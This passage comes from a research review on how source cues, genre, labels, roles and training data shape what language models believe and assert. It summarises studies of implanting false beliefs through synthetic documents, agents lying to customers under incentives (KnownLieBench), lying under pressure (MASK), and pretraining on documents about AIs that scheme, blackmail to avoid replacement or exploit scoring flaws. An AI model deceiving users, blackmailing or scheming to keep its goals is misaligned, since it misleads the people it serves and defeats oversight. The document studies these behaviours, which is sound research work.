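| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% |

The model still preferred newspapers to novels when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so it wasn't just matching styles. This preference varied by kind of fact, from 80% for birth dates to 55% for employers. In the Pythia family, larger models preferred newspapers to social media more strongly.

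Li and colleagues think that models favor styles whose content usually agrees with other text. To test this, they attributed biographies to invented newspapers and added neutral biographies that supported one group of newspapers more often than the other. The model came to favor the better-supported group in biographies of new people, for whom there was no supporting text. This happened even when the groups differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000.

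The preference for formal text disappeared when the neutral biographies agreed equally often with the newspaper and novel styles, and it reversed when they agreed with the novels nine times out of ten. These are fine-tuning experiments, so they show that agreement can produce such a preference, not that it did so in pretraining.

If the explanation is right, polished writing suggests only that a text agrees with other texts, and texts that agree can still be false. A press release written like a news report would gain credibility from the track record of news reports. On the subjects sellers write about most, models might learn to trust the sellers' style. Promotional text makes up less than a fifth of an unfiltered web sample, but it could easily be the majority of text on a subject such as mattresses.

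Sounding authoritative matters little, however, once enough text supports one side. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on large sets of documents that all assumed the same false claim. They rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the models believed the claim about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. A slight preference could decide the outcome in the biographies because equal numbers of documents supported each version, whereas here thousands of documents agreed and nothing else in the fine-tuning data contradicted them.

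Models show clearer preferences when the competing sources are in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight chat models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or product. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the attributions changed the probability of each answer. Both versions were plain tables, so differences in writing style could not explain the results.

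The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All 13 preferred a table with any source to one without. They also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, but a person's academic title or age made little difference. Most models usually picked an answer even when they had no real basis for choosing and "can't be answered" was an option. When the researchers asked directly which source was more credible, the preference was usually stronger, but in 38 of 195 comparisons it was the opposite of the one the model had acted on.

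Models tended to switch to the less credible source's claim if it appeared more than once, although repeating a claim adds no evidence. Schuster and colleagues reduced this bias by up to 79% through further fine-tuning, while keeping most of the models' original preferences. The models had all been through post-training, so their ranking of sources may not come from web text alone. None of the sources was a company, so the results don't show how models would rank a shop against a private individual.

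Models also have expectations about particular real publishers. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports such expectations about news outlets in models that process both images and text, and compares them with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets. It covers only eight outlets, mostly in English. It also warns that someone could exploit a trusted name to make false content seem credible.

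### Documents labeled false or fictional

The most direct source signal is a statement that a document is untrue. Slocum and colleagues tested such statements in their work on implanted beliefs. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They had one model write 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that take the claim for granted. They then fine-tuned another model, Llama 3.3 70B, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

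The trained model repeated the false temperature and also used it when asked to write software for a smart oven. It stood by most of the false claims even when a second model argued against it over four turns, or when the prompt included a statement that its recent training had contained something false. The exceptions were egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model sometimes used these to solve problems but recognized them as false when asked to criticize a text.

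Models in the same study held a false claim less firmly if they had only read it in their instructions, and they often abandoned it under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried a middle course by fine-tuning models on documents, each preceded by a tagged statement of the fact it assumed. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the models still gave way to repeated objections more than models that had learned a single fact from 10,000 documents.

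Slocum and colleagues then put a warning at the top of every training document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. These warnings reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether such a document was trustworthy, it detected the warning and identified the content as false.

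One kind of label did work. The researchers turned the documents into chats, with instructions that stated the false claims and told the model to pretend they were true. After training on these chats, the model didn't believe the claims when the instructions were removed. The same instruction worked less well at the top of an ordinary document. The researchers suggest that the model treated what it was learning as part of a role and kept its usual beliefs. This is a guess, but it fits the view of a model as a mixture of speakers.

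In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) found labels similarly ineffective in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. One set of training documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-meter gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Strongly worded notices before and after each document stated that none of it had happened. Across four tests with different sets of claims, only about 9% of the trained models' answers identified the content as fictional. Models trained without any notices averaged 15%, though the difference could easily be noise.

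Penman's alternative changes the training and leaves the documents unlabeled. Small networks, which Penman calls Goggles, alter the gradients before they update the model. Penman trained these networks to bring the model's answers closer to those of a copy whose prompt explained that the claims were fictional. On new documents, Goggles raised the share of answers that identified the content as fictional to about 91%. The model's score on TruthfulQA stayed at 70%.

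So even a small model can store a claim together with the information that it is fictional, but ordinary training on the labeled documents doesn't teach it to. Penman tentatively suggests that this may be because a document has far more tokens than the notice around it, so most of the training signal comes from predicting the document.

This fits poorly with the conditional hypothesis, which holds that a model keeps track of who says what. The label clearly identified the speaker as unreliable, yet the model still repeated the speaker's claims in its plain answers. But the model picked up a belief, not a habit of misleading people. A model that sincerely repeats the Sheeran story is honest but wrong, and would pass a test like MASK.

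Fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one claim also differs from pretraining, in which a novel appears among reviews and encyclopedia articles that discuss it as fiction. Models don't generally believe in hobbits, presumably in part because so much other text describes them as Tolkien's invention. An informal experiment by gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, is consistent with this. A bare statement that a document was false had little effect, but attributing the document to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert's denial, significantly reduced belief. gabeorosan guesses that models make better use of signals that resemble those in their pretraining data.

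Advertising often has no such surrounding text. Few people write articles pointing out that a mattress company's advice about replacing mattresses is self-serving. The advice is also plausible, and Slocum and colleagues' warnings had the least effect on plausible claims. A "sponsored" label at the top of the page may therefore do little to stop a model from absorbing what follows, though this would be easy to test.

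## How roles and genres change what a model asserts

A chatbot that recommends replacing a mattress every five years may have learned the advice as a fact, or it may represent the advice as false and repeat it because of the role someone gave the chatbot.

Suppose a model writes "this mattress never sags" although its prompt includes test results showing that the foam sags within a year. If a user dictated the claim for a sales page, the model is following an instruction. If the user wanted lines for a dishonest salesman in a play, the model is writing fiction. If the model is answering shoppers on the manufacturer's website, it is misleading someone who may rely on the answer.

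These cases overlap. A press officer who orders a false statement knows it is false, but the statement's readers don't. Confusion can also look like deception. When researchers at Anthropic reviewed the labels in a collection of deceptive model behavior, they changed about 25% of them and took this as a sign of how hard it is to tell confusion from deception.

### Lying under pressure

The MASK benchmark covers obedience and misleading but leaves out fiction. In Ren and colleagues' definition, a lie also requires the intent that someone accept the statement as true. They write scenarios, such as grant proposals and press statements, in which someone could plausibly use the answer to mislead an audience, but they don't check each answer for this intent. They exclude obvious role-play and silly requests, such as asking the model to say that the moon is made of cheese.

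Among the ten models with listed lie rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (26.6% of examples) and Grok 2 most often (63.0%). GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. The scoring uses other models to identify what each answer claims, and it matched human labels in 86.4% of 150 sampled examples.

Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, in a follow-up meant to remove the pressure, for instance by taking the model out of its persona. Its reports of having lied matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. So GPT-4o often made the false statement as part of the role and dropped it when the role ended. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o represented the statement as false while writing it, since it could have checked the facts afresh when asked.

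According to Scale Labs' breakdown of the 500 private examples used for its *MASK* leaderboard, 15% to 25% of the prompts in most categories, and about half of the disinformation prompts, include a direct request to take a position that contradicts the model's beliefs. In another fifth of the examples, the model is asked to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. This is very close to the pretraining task, and a model that continued each draft in the same vein would count as lying nearly every time. A high lie rate may therefore reflect a good deal of compliance and imitation. Ren and colleagues found that no category accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies.

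The prompt can also reduce lying. Adding a request to be honest and truthful raised Llama 2's honesty score by 12.2 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter version and 8.8 in the 13-billion-parameter version.

Some newer models lie much less. On the private set, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3% for honesty with its reasoning mode on. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, reports scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. These scores also count evasions and cases without a stable belief, which together make up roughly 25% to 35% of answers on the leaderboard. They therefore can't be compared with the original study's top figure of 46%, which covered only explicitly honest answers.

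The improvement isn't general. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes full runs on seven newer models. Most still fitted the old pattern, in which models with more training compute are less honest, but two were far more honest than expected. On the leaderboard, Mistral Medium 3 scored only 42.6%. The developers presumably train on much of the same web text, so gaps this wide probably have more to do with what they do afterward.

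### What a model represents while it plays a part

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) uses a game of Dungeons and Dragons to describe how people perform a fiction. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, who thinks life was better before bards came to court. Roberta doesn't have to agree with the Queen. She wants to keep the game going, and she decides what to say based on how she believes the Queen behaves.

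If a model performs in the same way, playing a character should change its statements but not what it represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five generic people of a period. For each character, they wrote 120 false claims that the character would have believed and 120 false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. Because all the claims are false, a difference in how the model treats the two sets should come from the character, not from a general drift toward falsehood.

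They used several methods to get Llama 3.3 70B to play these characters. The simplest was a prompt describing the character. A stronger method was to fine-tune the model on 300 answers written in character. The strongest, called Open Character Training, starts from a short document about the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer responses that fit this document, then trains it further on the character's descriptions of itself.

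A linear probe trained on 800 true and 800 false statements measured what the model represented as true. Its output was rescaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. After fine-tuning on in-character answers, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the probe's scores for falsehoods the character would have believed rose by only 0.05.

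The model's behavior also showed little commitment to these falsehoods. The researchers had the fine-tuned model assert one and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It stood by the claim only 14% of the time, and it often backed down while staying in character. It defended 65% of the true claims that the character believed, so it wasn't giving in to every objection. When a later question depended on the false claim, the model reasoned from that claim 35% of the time.

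Open Character Training had a deeper effect, moving the falsehoods about 0.12 toward the true end of the probe's scale. The model defended them 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time. It also denied modern facts more often than the original model did, by 37.5 percentage points. So a role can start to become something like a belief if the training is thorough enough. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly harmful, shifted the probe's readings even further.

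The probe is an imperfect measure of belief. After the lighter fine-tuning, the characters' falsehoods scored 0.43 on average. The training had added only 0.05, so they scored about 0.38 beforehand, well above an ordinary falsehood. The probe therefore seems to respond partly to how plausible a claim sounds, and Sturgeon and colleagues accept that it may track something like coherence or likelihood. This is less of a problem for the finding that the shift was small, because the shift was measured on the same claims before and after training.

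They trained a second probe to distinguish what a character would believe from what the character would reject. This probe's direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's, so the model seems to represent "Darwin would say this" separately from "this is true", much as Roberta keeps the Queen's opinions apart from her own.

Darwin, however, sincerely believed what he said, whereas a seller who hides a mattress's sagging foam knows about the flaw, so the experiment doesn't test strategic assertion. It does suggest that a model told to play the seller would still represent the mattress accurately internally, and so would praise the foam without believing the praise.

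### When the role is the model's own

Most users meet a model in one role, a named assistant. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests whether the model treats this role as one more character to predict. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain claim and that the claim is false. A model that only predicts its character should repeat the false claim when its prompt calls it Qwen, but not when the prompt calls it Claude.

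It did, to a moderate extent. When the belief was an obscure mistake in biochemistry, the model usually stated it more often as Qwen than as Claude, and most often when prompted to role-play as Qwen. The model adopted the mistake much less when it could hurt a user, for example by understating how easily a toxic compound forms. A pure predictor should have repeated harmful and harmless mistakes equally, unless it predicted that its character would avoid harm even when mistaken. When the documents were only placed in the prompt, the model reported that Qwen held the false belief but didn't act as though the belief were true.

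The researchers consider this mostly a negative result, because they had expected the model to adopt the false beliefs much more strongly. They also note that "You are Qwen3" may implicitly instruct the model to behave as the documents describe. That makes it hard to tell whether the model is predicting text or following an instruction, even in a test designed to isolate prediction.

### Lies for an employer

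Of these tests, the one in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes closest to asking a model to speak as a seller. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, has models act as customer service agents in eight areas, including refunds, security deposits and debt collection. Each of its 112 cases gives the agent a written policy and a customer's record, and in 64 the customer is owed what they ask for. Before the conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. The researchers score only the cases where the model answers this question correctly, so a false denial can't be due to ignorance.

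The same cases are then run with different private instructions to the agent. A neutral prompt asks it to resolve the request accurately. An incentive prompt tells it that, for example, cash refunds will count against its performance record, but doesn't mention lying. A third prompt tells it to deny the refund and make up a plausible reason, and includes examples. A separate judge model counts a lie only if it can quote a false claim from the conversation.

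The table shows how often some of the 18 models lied to customers who were owed something. The neutral figures are averages across three levels of customer trust, and the others are for medium trust.

| Model | Neutral | Incentive | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 37.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 84.4% |
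| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.5% | 33.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1% | 52.2% | 85.9% |

Across all 18 models, the average lying rate was about 25% with an incentive and 69% with an order to lie. MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied about equally often when ordered to, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied far more often than MiniMax-M2.7 when it had only an incentive. A test that only orders models to lie would miss this difference.

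The researchers call the incentive-driven lies "emergent", which overstates the case a little. The refund prompt also tells the agent to avoid a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation". A model could easily read this as permission to lie, so some of these lies may also come from following instructions.

With the neutral prompt, every model with reported results made false claims in at most 2.1% of cases. The average hypothesis, that a model applies one level of honesty everywhere, can't easily explain why the same model goes from 2% to 52% when only its private instructions change. The conditional and default hypotheses can both explain this. But the policy was in the prompt and all these models had been through post-training, so the low neutral rates don't show what pretraining alone would produce.

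KnownLieBench counts some lies that its knowledge check doesn't cover, such as invented fees. The 15 models with full records lied in 21.9% of conversations under the incentive. Counting only lies from conversations in which the agent never mentioned what the customer was owed lowers the rate to 14.7%. Like MASK, the benchmark doesn't count cases where an agent misleads the customer without saying anything false.

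The customer, played by another model, started each series of cases with high, medium or low trust in the agent. The level of trust hardly changed how often the agents lied, but it did affect whether the lies worked. Among the 11 models that lied most under the incentive, about 18% of lies to distrustful customers succeeded, compared with 58% of lies to trusting ones. An agent lying strategically would presumably lie more to customers who are easy to fool. The models seem to have responded mainly to their private instructions, although they could only infer a customer's trust from the conversation.

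In a side experiment, the researchers also looked inside two models as they answered yes-or-no questions about what a customer was owed. When the models were told to deny that the customer was owed anything, their internal leaning toward "yes" looked normal at the end of the customer's question and fell only as they began to answer. In Qwen3.5-27B, the leaning at the end of the question also distinguished customers who were owed something from those who weren't. This fits the role-play results, in which the accurate answer remained available inside the model even when it gave a false one, but it comes from only 16 scenarios.

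### Training an agent to pay what it owes

KnownLieBench also tested whether fine-tuning could change how often a model lies under the incentive. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the model's own conversations in which it had given customers what they were owed. On new cases, the model's lie rate fell from 51% to 40%. The conversations were selected for their outcome, not for truthful wording, so the model became more honest as a side effect of learning to grant the request, which left it little reason to make up a policy.

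Training the model toward the company's preferred outcome didn't clearly increase lying. This is weak evidence that the model resists such training, because it had far fewer conversations to learn from. Only 10% of its original attempts ended the way the company wanted, while 49% ended with the outcome the customer was owed.

Fine-tuning on conversations selected by whether they contained a lie didn't clearly change how often the model lied under the incentive. But with the neutral prompt, the share of its lies that succeeded rose from 41% to about 76%, whether the researchers had selected for lying or for honesty. They attribute the rise to fine-tuning on this kind of dialogue in general, not to either goal. In a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, lie frequency moved in the expected directions, but by too little to rule out chance.

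### Reasoning before answering

Letting a model reason before it answers can also make it more honest. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise. The model has to recommend either owning up or accepting the praise. The researchers varied the size of the raise and had the model answer either at once or after writing up to 64 sentences of reasoning.

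The models favored honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately, and less often as honesty required them to give up more. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally increased their honesty further. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

The content of the reasoning doesn't fully explain this. Yuan and colleagues gave another model the reasoning of Gemma 3 27B, cut off before it revealed a decision, and asked what the decision would be. The second model correctly predicted about 97% of the honest recommendations but only 53% of the deceptive ones, which is about chance. Much of the reasoning read like a balanced list of pros and cons, with no sign that it would end in advice to deceive.

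The proposed explanation is that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. Rewording a dilemma, generating a new answer or adding random noise to the model's activations changed deceptive answers to honest ones far more often than the reverse. Reasoning might work similarly, by moving the model between possible answers until it settles on the more stable one.

Simple arithmetic could explain part of this asymmetry. If a model answered at random, with an 80% chance of being honest each time, asking again would reverse 80% of its deceptive answers and only 20% of its honest ones, even if neither kind was more stable. A better test used equal numbers of each kind and blended the internal states behind two honest answers or two deceptive ones. In Gemma 3 12B, the model's probability for its answer fell below 50% somewhere along 31 of 192 paths between deceptive answers, but never between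 honest ones. In Qwen 3 4B, the two kinds differed only slightly, and only after the researchers added noise.

The results on MASK are also mixed. On the leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1% with its reasoning mode and 72.3% without. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 49% with or without reasoning, and o3-mini scored 49.7% at low reasoning effort and 46.8% at high. Reasoning about how to complete a dishonest assignment may just make a model better at completing it.

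The two tests also measure different things. In the dilemmas, the model advises someone else whether to deceive, and both options are stated. In MASK, the model makes the false statement itself. Yuan and colleagues chose to test recommendations because these are easier to control, and acknowledge that they don't capture what a model would do under stress. They studied only post-trained models, and ask whether deceptive answers are fragile because of training to follow instructions. If so, a base model might show no such preference for honesty, however long it wrote before answering.

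### Changing only the genre

None of these experiments isolates the effect of genre. MASK, KnownLieBench and the role-play studies instruct or retrain assistant models, which have already learned to follow instructions. A base model has had less of that training, so a cleaner test would give it the same facts under different headings and compare what it writes. Gao and colleagues came close when they put the web address of a trivia site or of 4chan before a set of questions, but they measured whether the model answered correctly, not whether it slanted its answers.

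An experimenter could start with a list of facts about a mattress, including its thickness and the fact that its foam sags within a year. Below the list, the page would continue either as an encyclopedia entry (E) or as a press release (R). Let f be a plain sentence that states the flaw and n an equally plain sentence that states the thickness. The effect of the genre on candor is then

D = log[P(f | E) / P(f | R)] − log[P(n | E) / P(n | R)]

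The second term accounts for the possibility that plain sentences are rarer in press releases on any topic. Suppose the press release heading cuts the probability of the flaw sentence from 4% to 0.5%, and that of the thickness sentence from 4% to 2%. The first probability falls by a factor of eight and the second by a factor of two, so D is log 4, or about 1.4. If D were zero, the heading would have changed the style without specifically suppressing the flaw.

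The flaw appears in the text in both cases, so missing information couldn't explain a positive D. A positive D wouldn't necessarily be a sign of dishonesty either, since a model that predicts press releases well should leave out what press releases leave out, and readers can see from the heading what kind of text they are reading. The conditional and default hypotheses both predict a positive D, so this test couldn't distinguish between them.

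## Experiments that change what the training corpus says

A model's response to a heading can show that it has learned something about a genre, but not which training text it learned this from. To find that out, an experimenter has to train several models on text that differs in one respect and compare the models. Several groups have done this with text about AI systems. If the web mostly portrays AIs as deceitful and power-hungry, a model told that it is an AI might predict the same behavior for itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the intentions of the people the system is supposed to serve.

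### Good and bad examples of AI behavior

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI companies, technical AI terms or villains such as HAL 9000, or that described robots and other intelligent beings in negative terms. Their blocklist flagged about 9% of the pretraining text. They chose to remove too much rather than miss something, so they also removed some documents on biology and government.

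Two more models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the total. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. Language models wrote these documents in many genres, including research papers, news articles, science fiction and film summaries.

Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. For each of 2,671 such questions, Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents of each kind. They held out another 1,503 questions, based on a textbook about AI safety, as a test and wrote no documents for them.

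They also trained versions on the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens of training. The table gives the share of misaligned choices when the prompt stated that the model was an AI.

| Training text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, matched | After post-training, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
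| AI text filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 46.8% | 41.3% |
| Bad examples at the very end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.6% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 19.9% |
| Good examples at the very end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 14.4% | 13.5% |

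Adding good examples changed the base model much more than removing AI text did. Adding bad examples throughout training raised misalignment by only 6 percentage points on the matched questions and had no effect on the held-out ones. But the same kind of documents had a large effect when they appeared late in training.

The unfiltered model's 45% is hard to interpret because guessing would score 50%. It also had the strongest tendency of any of these models to pick an option for its position in the list. A model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%, because Tice and colleagues averaged over both orders. The unfiltered model may therefore have had no clear preference, rather than a mild preference for behaving well. This matters less for the models that scored far from 50%, which clearly learned something.

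The models may have learned something narrow. Even the held-out questions have the same format as the matched ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both. Good examples lowered scores for traits such as manipulativeness in a separate personality test, but the models hardly differed on the broader Big Five traits. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, so their margins of error cover differences between prompts but not between training runs.

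Tice and colleagues also tried fiction. One set of stories inserted friendly AIs into old novels, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Another set followed a virtuous character whose name was a newly invented token. Both worked much less well than the documents written around the test questions. Tice and colleagues accept that those documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test, whereas much of the stories' text is plot and scenery. The comparison is weak evidence about fiction as a genre, because the two kinds of text also differed in what their AIs did.

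### What remained after post-training

Tice and colleagues gave every model the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The good examples from pretraining still made a difference afterward. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model that had seen good examples throughout made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

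The model that had seen bad examples throughout scored 21%, clearly better than the unfiltered model. The result was the same on the held-out questions and under every prompt Tice and colleagues tried. They suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the improvement began before post-training. The model's misalignment fell substantially over the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of bad documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues found no error in their setup that would explain this. The unfiltered model was also pretrained in an earlier project with nearly the same settings, so part of the difference could be chance variation between the two runs. When the bad documents came late in training, the post-trained model was worse than the unfiltered one, so any benefit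 from bad examples depended on when the model saw them.

After post-training, the unfiltered model made misaligned choices on 29% of the held-out questions without a system prompt, and on 39% when the system prompt was only "You are an AI assistant". The same prompt changed the filtered model's score by just one point. This is expected if the unfiltered model had learned from the web how AIs behave and applied it when the prompt mentioned an AI, which fits the conditional hypothesis better than the average one.

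The two versions of the study report different results on whether post-training's improvements last. The first version of *Alignment Pretraining* added the synthetic documents only in midtraining. Its base models had misalignment rates of 41% with unfiltered text, 61% with bad examples and 4% with good ones, although the model with good examples had also trained on filtered text. After post-training, the model with bad examples was still worse than the unfiltered one, at 60% against 46% without a system prompt. Both models returned to their original misalignment rates after further fine-tuning on about 120 million tokens of harmless quiz questions and Python code. The researchers took this as a sign that post-training had only suppressed what the models had learned earlier.

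The researchers withdrew that finding in a later footnote. When they repeated the test with much more data, the pattern disappeared, and they concluded that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". The February 2026 version reports that after fine-tuning on 728 million tokens, the models generally kept the levels they had reached at the end of post-training. The study therefore does not support the idea that models revert to their pretrained behavior after ordinary fine-tuning, though later work may find this under other conditions.

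### OpenAI's larger test

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither set. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, using example answers and reinforcement learning. It left out safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect.

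On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order. The gaps between them were smaller than in the original study, and all three models made far fewer misaligned choices. The gaps were even smaller on the held-out questions.

The pattern did not hold across seven chat-based tests. On five of them, good and bad documents led to similar results. The model trained on good documents was less likely to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, but the model trained on bad documents did better on a set of difficult dilemmas about human well-being. On every chat test, both models did at least as well as the model trained on neither kind of document. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about AI alignment, good or bad, may have made the topic more salient.

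One of the chat tests comes close to measuring honesty. OpenAI took anonymized ChatGPT conversations that reliably led models to deceive the user, had the tested model generate a new reply, and used another model to check the reasoning behind that reply for signs of deception. The kind of document the tested model had been trained on made little difference. It also didn't consistently affect how models behaved as agents, such as when they could secretly break rules or cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution.

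OpenAI warns that training on any additional text about AI might also make a model better at recognizing a test. In that case, some of the improvement would come from models behaving well because they suspected someone was watching.

### Reconciling the two

The studies contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Both found an effect on questions close to the training documents. OpenAI found that the effect faded on tests less similar to those documents. Tice and colleagues couldn't check this because their models were too weak to act as agents, so their smaller study leaves open whether documents about AIs change a model's conduct or mainly its answers to questions about AIs.

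The training differed too. Tice and colleagues' main models saw synthetic documents from the start, about 5.5 billion tokens, or 16 times as many as OpenAI's. Their post-training included no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. When choosing an option, their models weren't asked to reason first, whereas OpenAI's were. Any of these differences could explain the smaller effect in OpenAI's model.

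*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) provides the best evidence about which differences matter. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. One set of midtraining documents described AIs that follow a Charter, which shares out the work by rules such as giving the next job to whichever qualified crew has had the fewest that year. Another set described AIs that choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which both approaches lead to the same choice, so the examples did not indicate which motive was right.

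When a later test made the two approaches conflict, a model with about 110 billion parameters followed the Charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on 190 million tokens about the Charter. Replacing just 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favored the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the Charter about as often as before, even though it now rarely followed it.

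Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect, even without conflicting examples. In a smaller model, training on text about the Charter raised the rate of Charter-following choices by 34% over a control model after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When models did reason in writing, they sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

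OpenAI's reasoning training may therefore have erased much of the documents' effect, while Tice and colleagues' milder post-training left it in place. This is a plausible explanation for the differing results, but nobody has confirmed it by giving the 6.9-billion-parameter models OpenAI's post-training. Baines and colleagues also ran most conditions only once, in an invented setting.

Other documents may work better than the ones OpenAI used. Anthropic found that documents about Claude's constitution, a statement of the values it wants the model to have, improved alignment in situations very unlike those documents. So did stories about AIs behaving admirably. By contrast, training Claude directly on dilemmas similar to a test improved its score on that test but not on a wider set of audits. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical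 fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. This matches the result of the ships experiment before Baines and colleagues added conflicting examples. Midtraining seems to have the most influence over what later training leaves undecided.

### Is pretraining a minority influence?

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values. The group had published a scenario in which AI goes badly wrong, and some readers worried that such stories could help make them come true. The group replied that Claude behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator, even though most fictional robots are nothing like Claude. Claude also seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which is much less common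 on the web.

The group expected this imbalance to grow as developers spent more of their computing power on reinforcement learning, but acknowledged that it knew of no formal argument linking a training stage's share of computing power to its influence on a model's values. The ships experiment gives a reason to doubt such a link, because 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens. That result supports the group's conclusion but not its reasoning.

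The argument also relies on an experiment in which Anthropic trained models on documents that described Claude as either constantly exploiting flaws in how its tasks are scored or never doing so. Models trained on the first kind exploited such flaws more. AI Futures Project points out that this tendency dropped sharply after any post-training that addressed the model's behavior, and that fine-tuning on a set of documents gives them more weight than they would have in a web corpus. However, Anthropic says in its summary that the changes "can often persist through further post-training". Both descriptions could be right if post-training greatly lowered the overall rate but left a gap between the models.

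A reader objected that a model might fall back on characters from pretraining when a situation differs enough from anything in post-training. The reader's example was chatbots that encourage people's delusions, as a scheming flatterer in a novel might. One reply was that such flattery comes mostly from post-training, in which people rate friendly and approving answers higher.

Another reader worried that a capable model might scheme to keep its pretrained goals through later training. Someone replying for the AI Futures Project agreed that this could happen if a model could already scheme after pretraining. But they thought models would acquire that sort of agency during reinforcement learning, which would mostly replace their earlier goals.

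Anthropic has since put far more of the blame on internet text. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* reports the company's view that misaligned behavior in one of its models came primarily from text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Anthropic proposed this explanation after the fact, and says only that science fiction is the "most likely" source.

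The controlled results fall between these positions. In Tice and colleagues' base models, removing AI text from the corpus lowered misalignment by 14 percentage points on the matched questions. After post-training, the difference shrank to 4 points without a system prompt and 10 points with one that called the model an AI assistant. Post-training reduced the influence of the web but didn't remove it, at least with their fairly simple methods.

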